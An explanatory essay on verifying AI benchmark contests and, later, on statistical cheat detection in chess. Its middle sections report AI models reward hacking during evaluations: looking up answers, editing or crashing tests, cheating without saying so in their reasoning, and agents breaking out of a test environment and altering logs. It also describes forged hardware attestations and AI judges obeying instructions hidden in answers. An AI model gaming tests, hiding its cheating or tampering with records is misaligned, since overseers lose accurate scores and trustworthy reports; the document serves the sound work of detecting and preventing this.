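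NIST's tests of face recognition software come closer to what an organiser of commercial AI contests would want. Vendors whose sales depend on the ranking send NIST compiled programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers against photographs the vendors can't see. Compiled code is hard for people to read, so vendors can take part without publishing their methods. NIST also limits how often each vendor may submit.

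Vendors agree to submit their programs to NIST for testing because government buyers follow the results and the programs are small enough to run on ordinary processors. NIST can vouch for the program it received but not for the product a vendor later sells under the same name, so buyers have to ask for the tested version.

### Equal computers and reported costs

Limits on computing power mainly keep the competition fair. Without them, a rich entrant can run thousands of attempts at each problem and pick the best. Under AIMO's limits, every entrant gets one processor for five hours.

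Limiting the test machine doesn't limit what entrants spend beforehand. Nvidia's team won the second AIMO in 2025 with a model trained on 540,000 problems. Nvidia's *Math Test?* describes how, during the final days, members in the US submitted a model every evening and passed the results to colleagues in Europe and Armenia, who worked on it during their day. Few amateur teams can do this. Still, Nitarach scored up to 42 in the next contest by using an openly available model without training it further.

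Tight limits on the computer also change what the contest measures. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes removing parts of a language model with 176 billion parameters and storing much of the rest at three bits per number, so that it would fit within the ARC contests' limits. This takes skill that a customer with a bigger computer doesn't need.

When entrants use different amounts of computing, the organiser can publish the cost beside the score. The ARC-AGI-2 results from late 2025 show how much this matters:

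| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Winning Kaggle entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |

The first row comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and the others from ARC Prize's announcement of the results. Poetiq's score was more than twice the Kaggle winner's, at 150 times the cost. The two systems were tested on different hidden puzzles, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

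ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, which outsiders can check. But the entrant sets those prices, and a company could make its model look efficient by selling it at a loss around the time of the test. Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, avoids this problem. One CAR-bench track caps tokens at an average of 500,000 per task. But a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, so neither measure is enough alone.

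ARC Prize's policy is to spend no more than $10,000 on a single run with its hidden test. Yet every run on the hidden games listed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost more than $17,000. The limit may apply only to the older puzzles, but the policy doesn't include that exception. An organiser that makes exceptions to a spending limit should announce them, because other entrants might also have done better with more money.

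The harness can determine who wins, even when the model and the problems are the same. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that ARC Prize's harness had switched off two features that OpenAI's models relied on. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condenses long conversations. ARC Prize now publishes two scores for such models, one with its standard harness and one with the company's own features. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the first setup and 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 with the second.

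The choice of harness can change the ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness, but that Astra scored 100% with its own features. Both scores are useful, because the standard harness compares models on equal terms and a model's own features are closer to what a paying customer gets. The organiser should decide before the run which score determines the winner.

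### Why companies keep their weights

A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who copies its weights can run it without paying for the training. A contest organiser holding ten companies' weights would be an obvious target for thieves, and few organisers could protect the weights properly or supply the hardware to run them.

Companies may also refuse because a sealed run prevents most of the ways they could cheat. An organiser can't tell which reason matters most to a particular company, but it can offer ways to verify a run without taking the weights.

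### Inspection by rivals

MLPerf, a set of tests managed by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google run the tests on their own machines and submit their results with code and logs. Before publication, the entrants examine each other's submissions and can object to anything that breaks the rules.

The rules also require technical checks. For example, to detect whether a machine is saving answers and reusing them instead of doing the work, the tester sends the same question repeatedly and checks whether the machine becomes suspiciously fast.

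MLCommons can audit up to two submissions a round, one of them chosen at random. If 20 companies enter, each has a 5% chance of being chosen for the random audit. In the earlier example with a $20 million gain and an $80 million loss, deterring a cheater required a 20% chance of catching it. Most of the deterrence in MLPerf therefore has to come from rivals, who know the tricks and have a strong incentive to expose them.

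This works because everyone in MLPerf's main division uses the same published models, so entrants can reveal a lot without giving away their own weights. In a contest between closed models, a rival would have to inspect the weights a company wants to keep secret. An independent auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could inspect them instead, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

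### Attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. They can also produce attestation, signed evidence of which program is running there. A contest could use it like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The entrant registers hashes of its program and weights. The organiser inspects the program but never sees the weights.
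3. On the day, the machine starts in protected mode. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, and that software checks the hash of the weights.
4. The organiser sends a new random number, so that the entrant can't reuse an old reply.
5. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
6. The organiser checks the signature and compares the hashes with the registered ones. If they match, it sends the problems in encrypted form, readable only inside the protected area.

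The organiser then knows which weights ran without having a copy of them. If the inspected program sends out only the final answers, the company never sees the problems. In an ordinary API test, the organiser can't verify which weights ran, and the company can see the problems.

Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for large models and long texts. They tested individual processors. A frontier model spread across many machines needs every processor attested and the connections between them protected.

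The larger problem is that the entrant usually owns the machine. In 2025, TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between processor and memory. The attack recovered secret keys that could be used to forge attestations for Intel and AMD systems, and from there to undermine Nvidia's as well. It requires physical access to the machine, which an entrant has in its own data centre. An organiser should therefore hold attested runs in a data centre that neither it nor the entrant controls.

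Attestation also doesn't show how the company trained the model, so the signature is still valid if the model has memorised leaked problems. Unless the inspected program limits the number of attempts, the company can run it repeatedly and submit the best result.

### Mathematical proofs of a run

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on a chip. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, much like a hash. A language model's calculation consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which the company can express as a very long list of equations. The company then produces a short proof that the committed weights turned a particular input into a particular output. The organiser can check the proof quickly, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, the organiser learns nothing else about the weights.

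Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a method that took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of about 2,000 tokens. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes.

Contest answers are often much longer. Nitarach's system allowed up to 65,536 tokens per attempt and made eight attempts at each of 50 problems. If proving time grew only in proportion to length, proving one full-length attempt would take eight hours, and proving all 400 would take more than four months. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Faster methods and more processors would help, but an organiser would still do better to ask for proofs of only a few answers.

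It should choose those answers at random after the company has submitted everything. Suppose a company used a different model for 10 of 50 answers and the organiser demands proofs for five. The chance that at least one of the five is a false answer is

1 − C(40, 5)/C(50, 5) = 69%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If the company cheated on only three answers, the chance falls to 28%.

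The proof covers the whole input, so an organiser who also checked the input would find a hidden hint. But the proof can't show that this was the company's first attempt, or that the committed model had never trained on the problems.

### Testing whether an API serves the declared model

If the company won't provide attestations or proofs, the organiser can compare the model's behaviour in the contest with its behaviour elsewhere. A language model's answers vary partly at random, but each model has its own pattern of variation. The organiser sends the same questions many times to both versions and tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

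Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* and tried it on models they had altered in various ways. Its median detection rate was 77.4% with an average of ten samples per question. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released.

With a false-positive rate of 5%, one or two of 31 honest services would fail by chance, so 11 failures are far too many to be luck. But they don't prove fraud, because a service may have compressed the model to save money or changed a setting by mistake.

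A determined cheat can also avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text output struggle when a provider compresses the model slightly or uses a different one for only some of the questions. A company that recognises the organiser's account can serve it the promised model whenever a check seems likely. So the organiser should mix its test questions in with the real problems during the contest, and get the comparison answers through ordinary customer accounts. If the model is closed, the organiser has no published weights to compare with, so it can only test whether contestants and customers are getting the same model.

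### Assurance tiers

An organiser that accepts only sealed runs will exclude most of the best models. If it ranks all runs in one table, an entrant gains nothing by agreeing to stricter checks. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* avoids both problems by keeping separate rankings.

ARC Prize's Kaggle contests use fully private puzzles on offline machines. For its Verified leaderboard, ARC Prize runs commercial models itself through their APIs, using "semi-private" puzzles that the companies have promised not to store. It acknowledges that these puzzles may gradually leak. Its Community leaderboard lists results that it has reviewed only lightly and usually hasn't verified.

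ARC Prize's conditions for the Verified leaderboard are less convincing. A commercial API normally has to bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that companies with many customers are under pressure to make models that work beyond the test. But those companies also have the most to gain from a high score, and the rule excludes smaller companies that might be honest.

When outside teams submit a system for verification, ARC Prize checks its code and compares its scores on public and semi-private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within three percentage points of each other. This rule should catch a system that has memorised the public puzzles, but it may also reject systems that have not. Each set has 120 puzzles, so if the sets were independent random samples, the two scores of a system that solves half of such puzzles would differ by more than three points over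 60% of the time. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, which makes a false alarm less likely, but the margin still looks too narrow.

The methods in this section suggest four assurance tiers:

| Tier | What the organiser can verify | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed run on the organiser's computer | The exact system, its computing power and the absence of outside help | How the entrant trained it |
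| Attested run on hardware the organiser doesn't own | The registered program and weights | Training, and physical tampering with the machine |
| Organiser's test through an API | The questions, harness and answers | Which model answered, with how much computing or human help |
| Entrant's own run | At most, whether the answers are correct | Everything about how it got them |

Each tier needs its own ranking and winner. A company that advertises its score also has to include the tier label. ARC Prize lets entrants display its badge only beside verified scores, and it can remove results or ban companies that manipulate them. If the badge also named the tier, buyers would know whether ARC Prize had run the system on an offline machine or had only sent questions to the company's servers.

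## When the model itself cheats

Running the model offline on the organiser's computer prevents the company's staff from intervening, but the model can still cheat, even if nobody at the company told it to. It may find the answers on the machine or get points without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Why nobody has to tell it

Companies train models to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

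The score is only a proxy for what the company wants. In a programming task, the company wants the model to fix a bug, but the scorer checks whether certain tests pass. If the model removes the failing test, it gets the same score as for a real fix, and training makes it more likely to do so again. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of July 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted beliefs in OpenAI's o3 model about what a grader rewards. As training went on, o3's behaviour increasingly followed the grader.

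Like training, a contest has tasks and an automatic scorer, so a model that learned to cheat in training can easily do it again. The organiser should give no points for a result obtained this way, whatever anyone intended, because an answer that the model looked up doesn't show that it can solve the problem. An exception for unintended cheating would also be easy to abuse. A company could train its model on tasks with flawed scoring, let it learn to cheat, and truthfully say that nobody had told it to.

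Terminal-Bench is a leaderboard for agents that work through a computer's command line. According to its *Leaderboard integrity update*, a run scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, while a submitter who alters the test or supplies answers is removed from the leaderboard. The company OpenBlock lost its place for storing encrypted solutions inside its agent, and apologised.

The agent from another company, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The company designed this step and the model misused it, so it's hard to say who was to blame. Terminal-Bench gave those runs a score of zero.

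### How often models cheat

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of tests it had already run for other purposes. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that an AI tool read the logs and people checked every successful cheat it found. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, models cheated successfully in 0.3% of the logs, usually by finding a published walkthrough. On SWE-bench Verified, they did so by looking up a later version of the code in 0.1% of the logs and by tricking the tests in 0.2%. On a private set of tasks about attacking vulnerable servers, the rate was 4.8%, and models often cheated by crashing the server without using the intended flaw.

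These are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed some cases. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess at least one flag, and none succeeded.

DebugML's audit of leaderboard submissions, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found a higher rate in April 2026. According to Kouremetis, four models cheated in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

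The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat, including those that failed. It gave five models hacking tasks with a defined scope and rules, and used an AI monitor to read everything they did. All five tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with ability, and concludes that the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

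A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. This is another reason for organisers to check that every problem has a solution.

The highest estimates come from the security company Dreadnode, where Kouremetis and three colleagues tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. The models could search the web, and the solutions had been public for years. Each model tried each puzzle under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look up the answer. The severe version listed the forbidden actions and warned that the run was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure.

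| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs passed with cheating | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Runs passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

(The second row is calculated from the study's counts. One model produced no valid runs under the standard instruction, so that column covers 21 models.)

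Many models evidently cheated on puzzles they could have solved, so their clean scores without the standard instruction understate their ability by quite a lot. Kouremetis concludes that cheating inflated some scores up to fivefold, because GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles without the instruction and only two of those passes were clean. With the instruction, GPT-5.4 solved nine cleanly. The change was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 puzzles without the instruction, 11 of them with cheating, and 20 with it, all cleanly. Across the 21 models with valid runs under both conditions, adding the instruction reduced cheated passes from 75 to 30, while total passes went from 205 to 204.

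The results for individual models are rough because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition. Kouremetis estimates that chance alone can make two runs of the same model differ by about four puzzles. The overall fall in cheating is too large to be due to this variation.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The same Dreadnode runs give a cheating rate of 15% by CAISI's measure (successful cheats as a share of all runs), 33% by AISI's (attempts as a share of all runs) and 37% by DebugML's (cheated passes as a share of all passes).

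That leaves a large gap between CAISI's 0.3% and Dreadnode's 15.4% on the same measure and family of puzzles. Kouremetis suggests that other testers' standard instructions may already discourage cheating. That can't explain CAISI's lower figure, because its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its Cybench instructions failed to forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

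Differences in the models and their tools are a better explanation. CAISI's logs came from 2025 and earlier, and the only models in them that had solved a puzzle this way were o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest. Dreadnode also gave its models a search tool, while CAISI's had to reach the web through their programming tools. Dreadnode counted a run as cheating if the model searched for the puzzle or its original contest by name, even if it found nothing useful.

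Three models took both AISI's tests and Dreadnode's, so for those three, the choice of models can't explain the difference. The table shows how often each model tried to cheat.

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

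AISI's tasks came with rules, and its rates fall inside Dreadnode's range for all three models. The tasks were different, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that the two studies disagree less than their headlines do. A model's cheating rate depends on the rules, the tools and how easy it is to find the answers, so an organiser can't look up a single rate and subtract it from the model's score.

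### What to do with a cheated run

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

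METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR usually counts a cheated run as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

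Before the contest, an organiser has to decide whether to count a cheated problem as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out of the score. Suppose a model honestly solves 60 of 100 problems, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. It scores 80% if cheating counts as success and 60% if it counts as failure. If the organiser leaves out the cheated problems, the model scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, and has gained 15 points by cheating on problems it might well have failed.

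Counting cheated solutions as failures is the only one of the three rules under which detected cheating can't raise the score. It is harsh on a model like Claude Opus 4.8, which cheated on puzzles it could probably have solved. But the organiser can't know which ones, and can greatly reduce the problem by stating the rules in the instructions to every model. Like disqualification, losing the points is a weak deterrent, so the organiser may also need to penalise companies whose models cheat often.

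### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The worst results were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

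There are signs of improvement within companies too. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1%, more than three times that of Opus 5.5, though the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low rate can also mean that the models have become better at hiding what they do. METR warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

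Even a 4.1% rate of successful cheating would matter in a close contest. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a model could gain about 20 passes this way, or four percentage points, about three times the gap between first and sixth place in early 2026.

### Closing the loopholes

Many benchmarks are easy to cheat on. For *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an auditing tool in which an AI agent reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws and tries to earn a high score without solving any of the tasks. The agent can use only what a model could see and do in a normal run. It found a working exploit for each of the ten popular benchmarks they tested, and got nearly perfect scores on nine.

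BenchJack found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. They include scorers that share a computer with the system they score, correct answers that the system can access, AI judges that follow instructions hidden in a submitted answer, and scorers that only check for certain words. The audit shows what cheating is possible but doesn't measure how often models cheat, so its near-perfect scores are compatible with the cheating rates of fractions of a percent that CAISI found.

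The researchers then alternated between finding flaws and repairing them. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, the share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of the four, it fell to zero within three rounds. Another attacker might still find flaws that BenchJack missed, but an organiser should at least run this kind of audit before the contest.

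The most important fix is to separate the scorer from the system being tested. The scorer should run on another machine, accept only the submitted answer and ignore anything else the system has changed. SWE-bench Verified already does part of this by restoring its original tests before scoring. In CAISI's logs, five models had edited the tests, and none gained anything by it.

The organiser also has to remove every route to the answers. Dreadnode's models used web searches in 161 of the 167 runs in which they tried to cheat without being told to, so disconnecting the internet would have stopped most of these attempts. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline. For its hacking tests, it lets models install software and visit approved sites, because banning all internet use would also block legitimate work.

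Agents can also find answers on the test machine. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag it had left in a configuration file. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that enters such tests, describes leaks in all four agent benchmarks the company used. The company removed the project histories that gave away solutions and sent its corrections to the organisers. Newly written problems avoid most of these leaks.

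Instructions are the easiest defence to add, but they are not enough alone. Eight of the 22 models Dreadnode tested still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe version of the instructions. Web searches fell steeply, but runs in which a model looked for the flag in its own test environment rose from 15 to 20. The rules also have to state accurately what is forbidden. CAISI once told models not to look up further details of a vulnerability, although it didn't mind them downloading the affected program's source code. After it rewrote such rules, its log reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

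### Keeping and reading the record

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents altered some logs they could access, though the investigators saw no successful change to the original record. A competition's harness should therefore write the main log to a separate machine that the competing system can't access.

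Reading all of the roughly 168,000 messages from Dreadnode's runs would take one person about 470 hours at ten seconds each. To produce a ranking, organizers need to read only the successful runs, since the others earn nothing, and AI reviewers can do most of the reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems. Extra hidden tests, which CAISI suggests as another check, added very little.

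AI reviewers do worse on long runs. Dreadnode's judge overlooked some cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log it reviewed had about 111. The researchers added a program that searched for suspicious commands. When the program and the judge disagreed, the judge reviewed the case again, and a person handled any disagreements that remained. CAISI uses several AI reviewers and gives them the intended solution so that they can more easily recognise an unintended one.

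An organiser can find out how much cheating its reviewers miss by planting shortcuts in a few practice tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two kinds of shortcut to 89 existing tasks, so that the researchers can verify when a model has used one. The share of verified cases that the organiser's reviewers catch is an estimate of their detection rate, at least for cheating of that kind.

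Asking the model is much less reliable. In AISI's tests, models that had tried to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time. Reviewers can't count on the model's written reasoning either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

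*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit only if the model carried it out and the commands themselves show its purpose. The model's written reasoning can support a finding but is never required for one, so a model gains no advantage by writing less. AI reviewers read every run, and people check every finding. The published audit also lists 11 borderline cases that the researchers decided not to count, so readers can apply a different standard.

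Published traces let outsiders catch cheating that the organiser missed. The logs of SWE-bench leaderboard entries are online, so when users discovered that models could find fixes in a project's history, they could check how much this had affected the rankings. The organiser of a sealed contest can publish the traces and the problems after announcing the results. If it wants to keep some problems secret, it can publish the traces for a representative sample of the problems.

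Terminal-Bench now requires a trace for every successful run, checks them all with an AI judge and lets submitters challenge the judge's findings. It also promised to release the judge so that submitters can check their runs before uploading them. Releasing it is fair to honest companies, but a dishonest one could use the judge to find out which of its cheated runs would pass. The organiser can reduce that risk by running the entries itself and keeping some of its checks private.

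## Statistical detection in chess

A log can show that a model downloaded an answer, but chess officials usually have only a list of moves, and a computer's move looks the same as a person's. Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue. Chess programs, called engines, are now far stronger than any person, so officials worry instead about players who get help from an engine. They look for players who choose the same moves as an engine more often than their ratings can explain.

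### Regan's method

FIDE, the international chess federation, relies on a method developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, compares it to counting heads in coin flips. A strong amateur, rated about 2100, should choose the engine Stockfish's favourite move about 50% of the time. The expected share rises only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, roughly the level of the world's best, partly because the best move in some positions is obvious to everyone.

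The full calculation has four steps:

1. An engine works out how much worse each possible move is than the best one.
2. A model turns these differences and the player's rating into a probability for each move.
3. Adding up the probabilities of the best moves gives the expected number of matches.
4. The actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation, is the z-score.

For the second step, the simpler of two formulas in Regan's slides, *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, is

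*p* = *p*₁ · exp(−(*δ*/*s*)^*c*).

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the best move and *δ* is how much worse the other move is. The sensitivity *s* is lower for players who notice small differences, and the consistency *c* is higher for players who avoid large mistakes. For example, suppose a player has invented values of *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, and the best move has three alternatives that are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 pawns worse. The player is 37%, 14% and 5% as likely to choose these as the best move. Because the four probabilities add up to 1, the player finds the best move 64% of the time. A player with *s* = 0.05 and the same *c* would find it 76% of the time.

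If *r* is the probability of the best move in each position, the z-score, as *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) sets it out, is

*z* = (matches − Σ*r*) / √(Σ*r*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 256 moves in a tournament, with an even chance of matching the engine on each move. She should match it 128 times, with a standard deviation of 8. If she matches it 160 times, her z-score is 32/8, or 4. An honest player with her rating would do that well about once in 31,574 tournaments, according to another set of Regan's slides, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. For a player rated 2800, 160 matches would be normal, with a z-score of about 0.5.

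Counting matches doesn't measure how bad the other moves were, so Regan runs two more tests. One also counts moves that the engine rates equal to its first choice, and the other measures how much the player's errors worsened their position. He combines the three results into one z-score.

The full analysis takes hours per game, so Regan starts with a quick screening test that compares each player with broad averages. The screening test often raises false alarms. In 2023 it gave a score five standard deviations above normal to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only four points from nine games. Regan says the full test of a suspicious result most often shows that the player faced easier decisions than usual.

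Regan checked the method by running millions of trials on "Frankenstein players", artificial players put together from real ones, and confirmed that their scores followed the bell curve at every rating level. This is good evidence that the test rarely flags honest players by chance, but it doesn't show how many cheaters the test catches.

### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) approve only Regan's method. Without any other evidence, FIDE presumes that a player cheated if the z-score is above 4.25 online or 5.00 in person, and the player then has to prove their innocence. If there is other evidence, a z-score of 2.50 is enough to support it. For online games, such evidence can include video, the opinions of strong players and the circumstances of the game. A complaint based only on someone playing better than their rating counts as manifestly unfounded.

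FIDE bases these thresholds on "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof that the Court of Arbitration for Sport uses. It is stricter than the balance of probabilities but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. FIDE takes it to mean 99% to 99.9% confidence that the player cheated.

An honest player has a 1 in 741 chance of getting a z-score above 3, but the chance that a player with such a score is honest also depends on how many players cheat.

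Suppose 100,000 players each enter one online event and 1% of them cheat. A z-score threshold of 3 flags about 134 of the 99,000 honest players. If it also catches half of the 1,000 cheaters, about 21% of the 634 flagged players are innocent.

The next table extends this example to other thresholds. It assumes that the cheats' z-scores follow a bell curve centred on 3, with the same spread as honest players' scores.

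| Threshold | Honest players flagged | Cheats caught, out of 1,000 | Share of flagged players who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 615 | 691 | 47% |
| 3.00 | 134 | 500 | 21% |
| 4.25 | 1 | 106 | 1% |
| 4.50 | 0.3 | 67 | 0.5% |
| 5.00 | 0.03 | 23 | 0.1% |

A threshold of 4.50 almost never flags an honest player, but it misses 93% of these cheats. Someone who copied the engine throughout every game would score much higher than 5, so these thresholds mainly catch careless cheats.

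FIDE says that a score of 4.25 in online play makes the odds about 1,000 to 1 that the player cheated. If 1% of players cheat, this is roughly right as long as every cheater scores at least that high. In the table, only about one in ten cheaters does, so the odds fall to 100 to 1.

The difference matters more over the board, where Regan estimates that only one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats. At the lower rate, 100,000 players would include ten cheats. A threshold of 3 would flag five of them along with 135 honest players, so 96% of those flagged would be innocent. At 5.00, the odds of guilt would be about 350 to 1 if every cheat scored that high, but only 8 to 1 if 2.3% did, as in the table. FIDE's confidence therefore depends on the share of cheats who score that high, which nobody has measured.

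The calculation also assumes that the player's rating is accurate. A teenager who has improved quickly may be 300 points better than their rating, which would add about 12 matches over 256 moves and raise the z-score by 1.5. Their chance of scoring above 5 without cheating would be about 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a player with an accurate rating. An analyst should correct an outdated rating before calculating the score.

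A much lower z-score can be convincing when there is other evidence. Suppose an arbiter's observations make it equally likely that a player did or didn't cheat. Under the table's assumptions, a cheater is about 110 times as likely as an honest player to score above 2.50, so a score above that level raises the odds of guilt to about 110 to 1. This calculation only works if the observations are independent of the score. If a rival complained only because the player found so many good moves, using both the complaint and the z-score mostly counts the same evidence twice.

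### Help on a few moves

A strong player can gain a lot from an engine without using it often. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured this by having two equally weak engines play each other while a much stronger one advised White on a limited number of moves. White scored 0.51 points a game without help, 0.71 with one well-chosen piece of advice and 0.82 with two. By the Elo formula, one piece of advice added roughly 140 rating points and two added roughly 255. Advice at random moments helped much less, and even five pieces of it raised the score only to 0.59.

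These engines played at the level of a moderate amateur, rated 1500. Grandmasters make fewer big mistakes, so one good move would probably gain them less, but they also need less help to win a tournament.

Such cheating barely affects the z-score. Suppose the 256 moves in the earlier example came from nine games, and the player received the engine's best move twice in each game. She would have found about half of these 18 moves anyway, so she gains about nine matches, which raises her z-score by about 1.1. She then has less than a one in ten chance of reaching the supporting threshold of 2.50 and a negligible chance of reaching 5.00.

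If she does this repeatedly, however, the evidence accumulates. Over 20 such tournaments, her combined z-score would average about 5. Before seeing the scores, the analyst has to decide which tournaments to combine, because anyone who searches through thousands of players and picks each one's most suspicious run of events will find high scores by luck. Regan calls this the "look-elsewhere effect", after the same problem in physics.

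Keren measured how much players gain from cheating but did not measure how often they get caught. The detection rate for real cheats is hard to establish because nobody knows how many went undetected. FIDE could estimate it by paying volunteers to cheat in trial tournaments and giving Regan their games mixed with those of honest players. Some volunteers should use the engine sparingly, because a test with only obvious cheats would overstate the detection rate.

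### Phones, searches and closed accounts

Since statistics miss careful cheats, officials at in-person events try to stop players from getting help. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) set minimum requirements for different levels of tournament. Players may not bring phones, watches, pens or smart glasses into the playing hall, so officials only have to prove that someone had a phone there, not that they used it. Refusing a search or scan is also an offence. Some tournaments broadcast the moves 15 minutes late so that an accomplice elsewhere can't follow the game live and send advice.

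Not all the measures are public. For its amateur championships in Serbia, FIDE (2025) announced "visible and invisible, on-site and remote" measures.

Physical evidence can settle a case when statistical evidence is inconclusive. In October 2024, officials caught the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko with a phone at the Spanish team championship, as Chessdom reported. FIDE later revoked his title and banned him for three years, with one year suspended.

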